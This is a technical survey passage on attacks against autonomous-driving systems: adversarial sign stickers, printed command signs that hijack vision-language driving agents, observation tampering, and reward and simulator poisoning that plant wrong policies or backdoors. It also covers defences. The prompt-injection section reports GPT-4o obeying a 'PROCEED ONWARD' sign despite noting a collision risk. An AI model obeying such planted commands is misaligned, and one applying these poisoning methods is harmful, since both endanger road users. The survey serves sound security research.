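| What the car does with conflicting readings | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both and stops if either is a stop sign | A misreading at all ten moments | 35% |
| Keeps the first reading | A misreading at the farthest moment | 90% |
| Keeps the latest reading | A misreading at the nearest moment | 90% |

The same sticker could therefore succeed in about a third of one car's approaches to the sign and nine-tenths of another's. To reach 90% against the first design, the attacker would need a misreading rate of about 99% at each moment. The figure for the third design is probably too high, because a car that reads "stop" at 20 metres may start braking before a later reading replaces it. A pattern that works well at distances over 20 metres but poorly at 5 to 10 metres, as RP2 did when hiding signs, would suit an attack on a car that keeps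 its first reading.

Stop signs and speed limit signs also look very different, which makes the change harder. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used infrared light to compare several specific label changes and found stop sign to speed limit the most difficult. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a 30 cm infrared display in front of a real stop sign and caused misreadings, but the most common wrong labels differed from those its simulation had predicted. An attacker who only wants the car to miss the stop sign can accept any wrong label. The track test in the Negev and the measurement on four production cars included no attempt to make a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, so they do not show how often a production car would make that mistake.

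### Signs with written commands

A driving system that uses a vision-language model can also go wrong by reading a sign correctly and obeying it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) made signs that tell the vehicle what to do. They tested the signs on DriveLM, a driving agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. The model was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the open-weight InternVL2.5.

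The attacker can query the model but does not know its parameters. First, another language model proposes short commands, receives feedback on which ones worked and builds a list of about ten. An optimiser then searches for the combination of command, text colour and background colour that succeeds on the most images. The wording mattered more than the colours. When the researchers wanted DriveLM to proceed, with GPT-4o, commands from the list in plain colours worked 66% of the time, randomly chosen commands in optimised colours worked 58% of the time, and the full method worked 84% of the time.

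On images that the optimiser had not used, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 81.9% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, the rate was 51.3% with the signs and 33.1% without, so the signs added only about 18 percentage points.

Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and tested them with a small robotic car that had another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o's instruction was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with it to one side. One response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by an interpretation of the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as meaning that it was safe. A sign with harmless text would have been a better control than no sign, because it would have separated the effect of the command from the effect of adding an object to the scene.

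GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and Burbano and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for driving. In March 2026, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) still described how well such driving systems resist physical attacks as unclear. Attackers may also need less access than *CHAI* assumes. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method that chooses its written commands without querying the target model.

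Cars cannot safely ignore all written instructions, because they have to obey temporary signs and people directing traffic. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "TURN RIGHT" sign, which might direct a car around a roadblock or over a cliff. They tested seven vision-language models and found that many ignored useful signs, while those with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences blocked too many helpful instructions. Their own defence, which uses separate agents to perceive the scene and decide what to do, kept more than 95% of the helpful instructions and cut the success of misleading ones to about 3%. However, their two main sets of tests involved image editing and household tasks.

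Interference on public roads can be much cruder. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver stopped dozens of Waymo's driverless cars by pulling in front of them and surrounding them with traffic cones. The cars treat cones as marking a no-go zone, so they did not move. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the cars had recognised the cones correctly.

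## What a false observation does to a trained driving policy

A car whose planner acts on a misread stop sign will drive past the sign, whether the misreading comes from a sticker, a backdoor in the sign classifier or an intruder in the car's software. Researchers who attack trained agents usually measure how much return the agent loses or how often it crashes, and pay less attention to wrong labels.

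### A formal model of tampering

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Zhang and colleagues add an attacker, written as a function ν, who replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). Each step then works like this:

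the agent draws its action a from π(a | ν(s))

the world draws the next state s′ from p(s′ | s, a)

The policy chooses an action based on the false observation ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. The attacker must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of false observations possible in state s. For a faulty sensor, B(s) might contain every reading within a small error of the true value. For an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign, B(s) contains all the ways the altered sign can look to the car.

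The value of a state under attack is:

V(s) = Σ π(a | ν(s)) · Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the actions. The false observation affects only the first factor, while Q uses the true state and includes the effects of tampering on later steps. The stop-sign example has only one decision, so its original Q-values still apply. If the attacker makes the stop sign look like a speed limit sign, the policy continues:

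V(stop) = Q(stop, continue) = −9

Without the attack, the value was −1. The policy has not changed, and it will brake at the next unaltered stop sign. Making a speed limit sign look like a stop sign reduces the agent's reward by only 1.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, a repeated calculation converges on the value under the worst possible attack. The defender's problem is harder. Suppose the attacker can swap the two signs at will and always picks the more damaging observation:

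| Policy | Value at a stop sign | Value at a speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the observed sign | −9 | −1 |
| Always brake | −1 | −1 |
| Always continue | −9 | 0 |

Always braking is best at the stop sign and always continuing is best at the speed limit sign, so no policy is best at both. Zhang and colleagues used a different, three-state example to prove that this can happen. In that example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker falls in value from 100 to 0 under attack, while a policy that picks actions at random keeps a value of 50.

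They also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss ≤ α · D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |r|

D is the most that tampering can change the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. With a discount of 0.9 and a largest penalty of 100, α is 18,200. The real loss at the stop sign is 8, so the formula is far too loose to certify a car. It is more useful as a guide to training, because it implies that an agent loses little if its actions hardly change when its observations do.

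### When the faulty classifier is present during training

The policy described so far was trained on true observations. If the faulty classifier is already in place during training, its mistakes lower the agent's reward, and the agent can learn from them.

Let q be the share of "speed limit" readings that are really stop signs. When the agent receives that reading, braking costs 1 whichever sign is there. Continuing costs 9 at a stop sign and nothing at a speed limit sign:

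Q("speed limit", brake) = −1

Q("speed limit", continue) = −9q

Braking becomes the better choice once q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If q is 20%, continuing brings an average penalty of 1.8, so the agent learns to brake at both readings. It no longer runs stop signs, but it brakes needlessly at the 80% of "speed limit" readings that are correct.

The value of q depends on how common stop signs are and how often the classifier misreads them. Suppose half of all signs are stop signs, and the classifier misreads a share m of them but reads every speed limit sign correctly. Then q = m/(1 + m), which exceeds 1/9 when m exceeds 1/8. If only one sign in ten is a stop sign, q is at most 1/10, even if the classifier misreads every stop sign. Because 1/10 is below 1/9, the agent in that case learns to drive through every stop sign, which is the optimal policy given its observations.

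A backdoor in the classifier keeps q very small. Suppose half the signs are stop signs, one stop sign in 1,000 has a yellow note on it during training, and the classifier misreads 90.3% of those, as the BadNets network did. Then q is about 0.09%, and continuing at a "speed limit" reading loses 0.008 on average. The agent therefore continues, and loses an extra 8 at each stop sign where the note causes a misreading. If the training simulator contains no yellow notes, or gives the planner true labels without using the classifier, the agent cannot learn about the fault.

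After training, an attacker could put notes on every stop sign in a town. That would raise q there to about 47%, far above the threshold, but the finished policy no longer learns from its crashes. For a related reason, Zhang and colleagues distinguish their model from the usual model of imperfect sensors. The usual model gives each error a fixed probability, but an attacker can choose the worst moment to cause one.

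A planner that receives only the label "speed limit" cannot tell a misclassified stop sign from a real speed limit sign. An end-to-end network could in principle, because it receives the image. If its training included enough stop signs with notes on them, and enough crashes at those signs, it could learn to brake there and still continue at real speed limit signs.

### The first attacks on trained agents

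The earliest experiments used Atari games. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four games with three algorithms, one of them deep Q-learning. They then altered every image the finished agents received, using a method from research on image classifiers:

η = ε · sign(∇J)

Here η is the change to the image and ε is the most that any pixel may change. J measures how far the policy is from choosing its preferred action, and the gradient ∇J shows which way to change each pixel to increase J. An attack on a classifier would use the correct label, but an agent has none, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent's preferred action was correct.

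In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, so this change is about a quarter of one level in an 8-bit image and would vanish if the image were saved in that format. The attacker would have to alter the pixel values in software, after the camera had captured the image. Other versions of the attack changed a few pixels by a lot, and one drew a fake ball in the game Pong. Attacks computed on one agent also worked on others trained for the same game, though less well. Huang and colleagues suggested that someone might attack a car in the same way by putting paint on the road.

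A month later, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that altering every frame is wasteful and easier to detect. In Pong, a wrong move matters only when the ball is near the paddle. In one game they illustrate, altering the image at step 25 had no effect on the score, while altering it at step 84 made the agent miss the ball. They chose their moments by measuring how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst:

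c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker alters the image only when c passes a threshold. Deep Q-learning doesn't produce action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues first converted its Q-values into probabilities. With the same conversion, the agent in the stop-sign example has a c of 0.999 at a stop sign and 0.46 at a speed limit sign. If the threshold were 0.9, the attacker would alter only the images of stop signs. Across five Atari games, altering the image at an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as altering it at every step.

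The second attack leads the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. A video model predicts what the screen will look like after a series of actions, and a planner tries 2,000 series to find one that ends near the target. The attacker then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action in the plan, and plans again from wherever the agent ends up. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in the other two, where enemies appeared at random and the video model predicted poorly.

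### What later observations can correct

A driving agent makes a new decision many times a second, so it can often recover from a mistake. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, makes ten decisions a second and sees a stop sign from 30 metres away. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop. It does not need to brake for the first 20 metres, so it can misread the sign in any of those 20 frames and still stop in time if it reads the sign correctly afterwards.

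The last 10 metres are less forgiving. If the car misreads the next n frames, it has 10 − n metres left and must brake harder:

braking needed = 10² / (2 × (10 − n)) = 50 / (10 − n) m/s²

One misread frame raises the required deceleration from 5 to 5.6 m/s², a change the passengers might barely notice. Three raise it to 7.1 and four to 8.3. If the brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², the car will enter the junction whatever the policy does, even if the sign is read correctly after the fourth misread frame.

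An attacker with access to the software could therefore succeed by altering four of the 30 frames. An attacker who uses a sticker cannot choose which frames to alter, but the sticker appears in all of them. The errors it causes tend to persist through the few metres that matter, unless the pattern fails at close range.

A car can also correct some steering errors. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* that when a car starts to swerve, its camera shows it heading the wrong way and the controller steers it back. An attack that works on a recorded drive may therefore fail when the controller is steering, because the recording contains only the views from the original path. *AD²* (2026) likewise describes open-loop tests as insufficient and compares end-to-end driving systems under attack in closed-loop simulation.

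### Painted roads and roadside patterns

Huang and colleagues mentioned paint on the road as a possible attack in 2017. Boloor, He and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). They drew black lines on the road that a human driver would ignore. The lines caused both of the end-to-end driving models that came with CARLA, one trained to imitate people and one trained with rewards, to leave their lane.

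The lines worked better against the driver trained by reinforcement learning than against the one trained by imitation. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the first driver already performed worse in unfamiliar settings. That is why the researchers concentrated on the imitation-trained driver.

In a longer study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues searched for the most damaging lines. Testing each pattern took a simulated drive of 20 to 40 seconds, so they used an optimiser that chose the next pattern based on the results of earlier trials. After 400 random trials, it ran 600 guided ones for each type of road. Collisions occurred in 95.2% of the guided trials on a right turn, 7.5% on a straight road and none on a left turn, although 99.8% of the left-turn trials put the car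 in the opposite lane. The optimiser kept testing patterns similar to those that had already worked, so these percentages are not the chance that any given line would cause a crash.

The researchers also examined which parts of the image activated the network most strongly. On the right turn, the network seemed to mistake the lines for a kerb or barrier like those it had seen on left turns, and the car steered sharply left. On the straight road, the car sometimes recovered after swerving. The researchers attribute this to its training from randomly shifted starting positions.

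Controlling where the car went was much harder than making it crash. Boloor and colleagues tried to make the car take a different route through a junction without a collision or lane violation. They succeeded in 25.9% of attempts to make a right-turning car go straight, but in only 1.4% of attempts to make one turn left. They never made a car that was going straight turn left.

Yang and colleagues designed their patterns to withstand the car's corrections. They recorded three drives along each stretch of road, one normal and two with small steering errors added, and digitally painted the same rectangles into all three videos. They adjusted the rectangles to change the steering as much as possible across the three videos, so that the pattern would still work after the car had begun to drift. In 40 CARLA scenarios with the imitation-trained driver, this method produced stronger attacks than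 the earlier optimiser and needed about a tenth as many simulated drives.

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to steer a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning to a state they chose, such as off the road on the right. They placed one patterned rectangle beside the track in CarRacing, a simple game seen from above. To design the pattern, they trained a model to predict the next view from the current view and the agent's action, then adjusted the pattern until the predicted views over 25 steps came close to a picture of the target state.

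The pattern reduced the driver's total reward by 17.7% on a straight section, 32.3% on a left turn and 32.2% on a right turn. Random patterns had no effect on the straight section or the left turn, but reduced the reward by 10.7% on the right turn. The car reached roughly the right place but didn't face exactly the right way. The attack weakened when the rectangle moved partly out of view, and the attacker needed full knowledge of the policy. Unlike Lin and colleagues, who computed a new alteration at every step, Buddareddygari and colleagues had to find one pattern that worked for the whole drive, as someone with a real billboard would.

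Some driving policies resist false readings because they have few actions to choose from. He, Zhao and Mori tampered with the angle and position sensor readings given to a Q-learning policy in the racing simulator TORCS (*Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a poster at a 2024 security conference). The attack almost never worked, because the policy had only five steering settings and the false readings were too small to move it from one to another. When the researchers instead changed the chosen setting to a neighbouring one, the attack succeeded in about 60% of runs under one trigger condition and 78% under another. They had not optimised the false readings, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. The choice between braking and continuing also offers few options, but misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign is a large error that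 could still change the action.

### Attacks that learn when to strike

In more recent experiments, the attacker is often also a reinforcement learning agent. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained one to cause crashes during a left turn across traffic in the SUMO simulator. The driving agent observed its own speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and chose how hard to accelerate or brake. The attacker could change each observed value by at most ε and received a reward only for a collision. An attacker rewarded for any reduction in the driving agent's return might learn only to make the ride slow or uncomfortable.

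Without an attack, a driver trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, completed every turn. Under attack, it completed 3.5% of turns at an ε of 0.03 and 1% at 0.05. In one test drive that Fan and colleagues examined step by step, the drivers that crashed did so around steps 15 to 20, after a series of false readings that each changed the acceleration slightly. The errors added up until the car was in a dangerous position, so no single reading had to cause the crash. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) describes another attack applied only at selected moments, which was tested on the same kind of turn and on merging from a slip road.

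In *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026), the attacker replaces either the camera image or the car's numerical data, such as its speed and planned route, with the version from ten steps earlier. Each input is a genuine reading, but the two no longer describe the same moment. A delayed image could show the road before a stop sign came into view. This attack falls outside the formal model of Zhang and colleagues, who assume that the false observation depends only on the present state.

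The attacker could act on up to 30 of the 50 steps in a drive. It had access to the action the driver would take but not to the driver's parameters. Xiong and Chang tested the attack in heavy traffic in CARLA, with 250 drives for each combination of driver and attack. It raised the PPO driver's collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6%. When they delayed a random input at random moments, the rate was 4.0%, so the damage came from choosing both which input to delay and when. The attack raised the collision rate of a driver built on a vision-language model from 2% to 62%, and random delays did not harm that driver either.

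None of these driving experiments used a real car. They gave the attacker the policy itself, its outputs, or many practice drives against it. The 2025 and 2026 attacks also require control over the data inside the vehicle.

### Training against altered observations

Zhang and colleagues found that simply training an agent on altered observations, a natural defence against such attacks, often fails. On one simulated walking robot, attacking half the training steps reduced the agent's score from about 4,600 to below zero, even when it was tested without an attack.

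Their own method adds a penalty to the training, based on their limit on the damage. For deep Q-learning the penalty is:

penalty = Σ max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the agent's best action in the true state s. The inner maximum covers every other action a and every false observation ŝ in B(s), and the sum runs over the states in a batch of training data. The penalty is lowest when a* beats every alternative by at least the margin c, whatever the attacker shows the agent. These are the scores on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road:

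| Training | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacks on half the training frames | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Penalty for changed actions | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The protection lowered the agent's score by 4 points out of 34, or about 12%. In some other tasks it didn't lower the score at all, and on a simulated humanoid robot the protected agent scored higher even without an attack. But the Freeway attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255, while a sticker changes a small area completely.

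The same approach reduces performance more when it is applied to sign labels. If the attacker can change "stop" to "speed limit", the penalty pushes the agent towards taking the same action for both. In the stop-sign example, the agent would brake everywhere and lose 1 unit of reward for every real speed limit sign.

Another approach is to train the agent and an attacker in turn, so that each adapts to the other. Zhang and some of the same colleagues proposed this in a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) applies alternating training to a left turn in SUMO. Fan and colleagues train their driver against the attacker that caused the crashes, with two constraints. The driver's actions must stay similar with and without tampering, and its actions on true observations must carry a low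 risk of collision. They compared it with the PPO driver and with DARRL, an earlier robust training method for driving:

| Driver | Turns completed, no attack | Turns completed, ε = 0.03 | Turns completed, ε = 0.05 | Average speed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 13.05 m/s |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 12.78 m/s |
| Fan and colleagues | 100% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 12.57 m/s |

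Without an attack, the new driver was 3.7% slower than PPO, a small loss for the protection. The 87.2% is probably too favourable. An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.05 can do everything that one limited to 0.03 can, so the driver should never do better against the stronger attacker. If the same trained driver faced both, its true worst case at 0.05 is 74.5% or lower, and the attacker failed to find the most damaging changes.

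Two other driving policies in the comparison had learned to avoid unsafe actions but had never trained against an attacker. Both completed more than 90% of turns at an ε of 0.01, but only 4.8% and 7.0% at 0.05.

DARRL did much worse when Xiong and Chang rebuilt it for CARLA. Delayed inputs caused collisions in 18.6% of its drives, about half the rate for PPO. But under an attack that altered observations, which DARRL is meant to resist, it crashed in 32.2% of drives, compared with 16.8% for PPO, which had no such protection. This does not prove that the method is at fault, because the rebuilt version may differ from the original and the CARLA driver used camera images as well as numerical data. Still, a developer could not assume from the SUMO results that the same training would protect a driver that relies on a camera.

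## Changing rewards or the training environment to teach the wrong policy

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's training does not need to make it misread a stop sign. The agent can read the sign correctly and drive on anyway, because it has learned that driving on pays better. In the stop-sign example, braking at a stop sign is worth −1 and continuing is worth −9. Suppose the attacker adds a bonus b to the reward whenever the agent continues at a stop sign:

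Q(stop, continue) = −9 + b

Once b exceeds 8, continuing is the better choice, and an agent that learns perfectly will run every stop sign. A better camera or sign classifier would not prevent this, because the agent already identifies the sign correctly.

Other changes to the training have the same effect. This table gives the point at which continuing becomes as good as braking:

| What the attacker changes | Original value | Value at which the two actions tie |
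|---|---|---|
| Reward for continuing at a stop sign | 0 | 8 |
| Reward for braking at a stop sign | −1 | −9 |
| Both of those rewards | 0 and −1 | 4 and −5 |
| Reward for a crash | −100 | −11.1 |
| Chance of a crash after continuing | 10% | 1.1% |
| Chance of a crash after braking | 0% | 8.9% |

Reducing the penalty for crashes would make the agent drive carelessly everywhere, not only at stop signs. The attacks in the last two rows change how the simulated world responds rather than the rewards, for example by making cross traffic give way or the car behind fail to stop.

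Testing this agent with the original rewards would expose the problem at once, but reusing the tampered rewards would hide it. With a bonus of 9, an agent that runs a stop sign scores 0 on average and one that brakes scores −1, so the dangerous agent appears to drive better. An attacker could also plant a backdoor by giving the bonus only when a trigger is present.

### Altering recorded rewards

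Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method. Their attacker wants the agent to learn a particular policy π† and changes the recorded rewards as little as possible:

minimise over r: ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to: Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Here r⁰ is the list of original rewards, r is the altered list, and Q holds the values the agent will compute from r. The margin ε rules out ties, so the target policy becomes the only optimal one. The attacker can measure the size of the change in several ways, such as the sum of all the changes or the largest single change.

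The victim uses offline reinforcement learning. It counts how often each action led to each next state, averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, and computes the best policy for the resulting model of the environment. The attacker has the complete data and knows this procedure, but can change only the rewards. The data must contain every action in every state at least once.

Under these assumptions, the attacker can teach any policy at all. The proof relies on the fact that every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one set of rewards. The attacker can write down a table in which the target action is worth ε in every state and all other actions are worth 0, then work backwards:

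reward for the target action = ε − γε = (1 − γ)ε

reward for any other action = 0 − γε = −γε

With a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 1, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. This wipes out the original task, so it is an expensive way to attack, and an optimiser can usually find a cheaper one. If the cost is the largest change to any single reward, the cheapest attack lies between two limits:

½(1 − γ)g ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)g

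The gap g is the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. In the stop-sign example, with a negligible margin, g is 8 and the limits are 0.4 and 7.6. The attack in the table changes each reward by 4, which is between these limits.

If the attacker wants to limit the total change to the rewards, the attack is easier when the wrong action is rare in the recording, because there are fewer rewards to alter. For example, a recording of careful drivers might include 1,000 cases of braking at a stop sign and five of continuing. The attacker could raise those five rewards by just over 8 each, for a total change of about 40.

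In the experiment closest to driving, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded steps how to reach a point and stop there. The attacker changed the rewards to make it stop one unit away instead, and the vehicle learned to do so. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was 0.73, against 112.94 for the original rewards. A typical reward of size 5.6 therefore changed by about 0.04. The attack only moved the destination and left the vehicle's responses to position and speed almost unchanged, so teaching it to ignore a hazard could require much larger changes. In a small grid world, sending the agent along a different path to its goal took a change of 2.64 by the same measure, against 21.61 for the original rewards, or about 12%.

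The vehicle example also shows a limit of the guarantee. The vehicle's controller computes the force to apply as a linear function of position and velocity, so an attacker can teach it only linear policies, and not all of those.

### Attacking an agent while it learns

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes the feedback at each step while an agent learns by acting. In this setting, there is no finished dataset to edit. The attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the agent's learning algorithm. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting future rewards.

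A world with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, too many for an attacker to compare with the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to compare the target only with the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state. With this shortcut, their program computed a reward attack on a 100-state world in less than a second.

For attacks during live training, Rakhsha and colleagues leave the target action's reward alone and penalise the alternatives, because the attacker would have to add a bonus every time the agent took the target action. In the stop-sign example, the attacker would subtract just over 8 from the reward for braking. As the agent learns to continue, it brakes less often, so the attacker alters fewer rewards. If the agent meets 10,000 stop signs during training and brakes at 200 of them, the penalty requires 200 altered rewards,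 while a bonus for continuing requires 9,800.

They proved that this attack works on any agent whose own mistakes become a vanishing share of its steps. The share of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy shrinks towards zero, and so does the average size of the attacker's changes. In a test with four states, the total size of the changes kept growing steadily when attacks also altered the target action's rewards. But when the attacker changes the environment only once, before training, altering the rewards of all actions can require a much smaller total change than altering only those of the alternatives.

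Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker more information. Their attacker also sees the agent's Q-values at every step, but can change each reward by at most Δ. The team, a different one from the Zhang and colleagues who modelled false observations, proved two thresholds for a Q-learning agent:

the attack must fail in the long run if Δ < ½(1 − γ)g

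the attack can succeed if Δ > ½(1 + γ)g

These limits match those that Ma and colleagues found for recorded data, apart from the margin. The first limit comes from adding up the tampering over time. Changing every reward by Δ shifts a Q-value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can close a gap of twice that amount by raising one action's value and lowering the other's.

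For the stop-sign example, the thresholds are again 0.4 and 7.6. The true figure is about 3.8, because each approach to a sign gives the attacker only one or two rewards to alter. Small changes can accumulate over a long drive, so the lower threshold is more relevant there. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between right and wrong actions. Multiplying all rewards by ten would widen the gaps, but it would help only if the attacker's limit did not also grow.

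An attack that ignores the agent's progress applies the same change to an action every time and waits for the agent to explore. An adaptive attack calculates the reward that will reverse the agent's preference at its next update. Suppose an agent with correct Q-values and a learning rate of 0.1 tries continuing at a stop sign and does not crash. If the attacker adds δ to the reward, the update is:

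Q(stop, continue) ← −9 + 0.1 × (δ + 9) = −8.1 + 0.1δ

To lift this above −1 in a single step, δ must exceed 71. This attack is faster than the steady bonus but needs a change almost nine times as large.

The researchers tested both approaches on an agent in a row of five cells, where each move earned a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal earned 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it reached the end farthest from the goal. The researchers counted how many of the first 100,000 steps the agent spent without the target policy. The count was 9,430 for a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 and 30.4 for an adaptive attack with a limit of 1. Much of that difference comes from the limits, since adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones when both had a limit of 0.1. But when both had a limit of 2, the count grew exponentially with the length of the row for the fixed attack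 and only linearly for the adaptive one.

### Attackers with less knowledge

An outsider would rarely know a company's exact rewards, let alone its agent's Q-values. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack that starts without knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and provably performs nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. But the attack targets a series of agents, which gives the attacker repeated chances to learn about the environment.

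Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that use neural networks instead of small tables. They altered rewards at a small fraction of training steps, again without knowing the algorithm or how the environment worked. The attacks succeeded against several widely used algorithms, including deep Q-learning and PPO, on standard control tasks and simulated robots. Their attacker only needed the agent to learn a policy that performed badly, which is easier than teaching it a chosen policy.

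*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises when an attack is possible in linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features. An agent that uses such a model estimates rewards from these features rather than separately for each state. If two junctions share features, changing what the agent learns about one also changes what it learns about the other, so the attacker may be unable to teach it the wrong action at the first without affecting what it learns about the second.

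*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform* (Hosseini, Houti and Qadir, 2023) used PPO to train an agent to drive from camera images in the simulator of Duckietown, an open platform for small robot cars. According to Duckietown's summary of the study, tampering with the rewards made the agent drive in the opposite direction of the road, and altered images made it drive in circles. The researchers left tests on the physical robot to future work, and the task was lane following, which involved no decision about a road sign.

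All of these attackers need access to the rewards during training, which may continue after the first car is sold. Demontis and colleagues note that manufacturers may periodically update the policies in deployed vehicles, and any retraining for an update gives an attacker another opportunity.

### Tampering with the simulator's settings

A simulator may be easier to reach than the reward code, especially if another company supplies it. However, an attacker who can change only how the world responds cannot teach every policy. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that if every action earns the same reward in every state, no change to the transitions makes one policy better than another. At the stop sign, removing all risk of a crash would give continuing an advantage of only 1. To create a larger advantage, the attacker would also have to make braking dangerous.

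Their method makes the alternatives to the target actions more likely to lead to the worst state, without changing the consequences of the target actions themselves. In the four-state test, reward attacks worked at every margin up to 1, while attacks on the transitions became impossible at margins above 0.85.

That attacker could adjust the transition probabilities of each action separately. In Xu's doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker could change only general settings such as terrain and wind. In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a hilly grid, where the difference in height between two cells affected the chance of moving from one to the other. The attacker, another reinforcement learning agent, observed the victim's policy and adjusted the heights to make a chosen path the best one.

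By the end of training, the victim took the attacker's chosen action in nearly 100% of the target states. Xu also ran the adaptive reward attacks of Zhang, Ma and colleagues on the same task, and these reached 85% with their hand-designed strategy and 40% without it. Changes in height and changes in reward have no common scale, so the higher percentage does not prove that the terrain is more vulnerable than the rewards.

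In a second version, the attacker did not know the learning algorithm or how the settings affected the world. It saw only the victim's states and actions, which a neural network condensed into a short summary. On a 6-by-6 grid, this attack did about as well as the one with full knowledge, but it changed the heights substantially. They were about 54% away from their original values on Xu's scale, and about 40% away even under the heaviest penalty for changing them.

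Xu then attacked agents in LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, by changing only the wind. The attacker wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing, and could adjust the wind once every 80 training episodes. An agent using deep Q-learning flew almost exactly as the attacker wanted after two rounds of changes, and a PPO agent passed 90% similarity to the target behaviour within three. Xu measured similarity with the attacker's own summarising network, so this measure is less independent than a count of failed landings. Both agents still flew the attacker's paths when Xu tested them without the altered wind. Restoring the original settings before testing would therefore reveal the bad behaviour but not remove it.

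An attack prepared on one kind of agent also worked on others. The wind strategy learned against a PPO agent succeeded in two rounds against a deep Q-learning agent and in ten against an agent using an older, slower learning algorithm. An attacker could therefore practise on a private copy of a simulator without knowing which algorithm the developer uses. Driving simulators have comparable settings, such as road friction and how readily other drivers give way, but neither of Xu's tasks involved traffic.

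### Altering images during training

An attacker can also teach a wrong policy by altering what the agent observes while it trains, without changing the rewards or the environment. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tried this on a deep Q-learning agent playing Pong. Their attacker could change the pixels of each frame but not the score.

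The attacker first trains a separate agent to lose at Pong and uses its policy as the target. While the victim trains, the attacker also trains a copy of the victim's network on the same experience. At each step, the losing agent picks an action, and the attacker alters the next frame so that the copy rates that action highest. The victim then receives the altered frame.

This interferes with learning because the target Y includes the best Q-value at the next observation:

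Y = r + γ · max Q(s′ + δ, a′)

The reward r is genuine, but the alteration δ changes which next action appears best and its estimated value. The attacker does not need the victim's parameters, because more than 70% of such changes transferred to a second network in a separate test.

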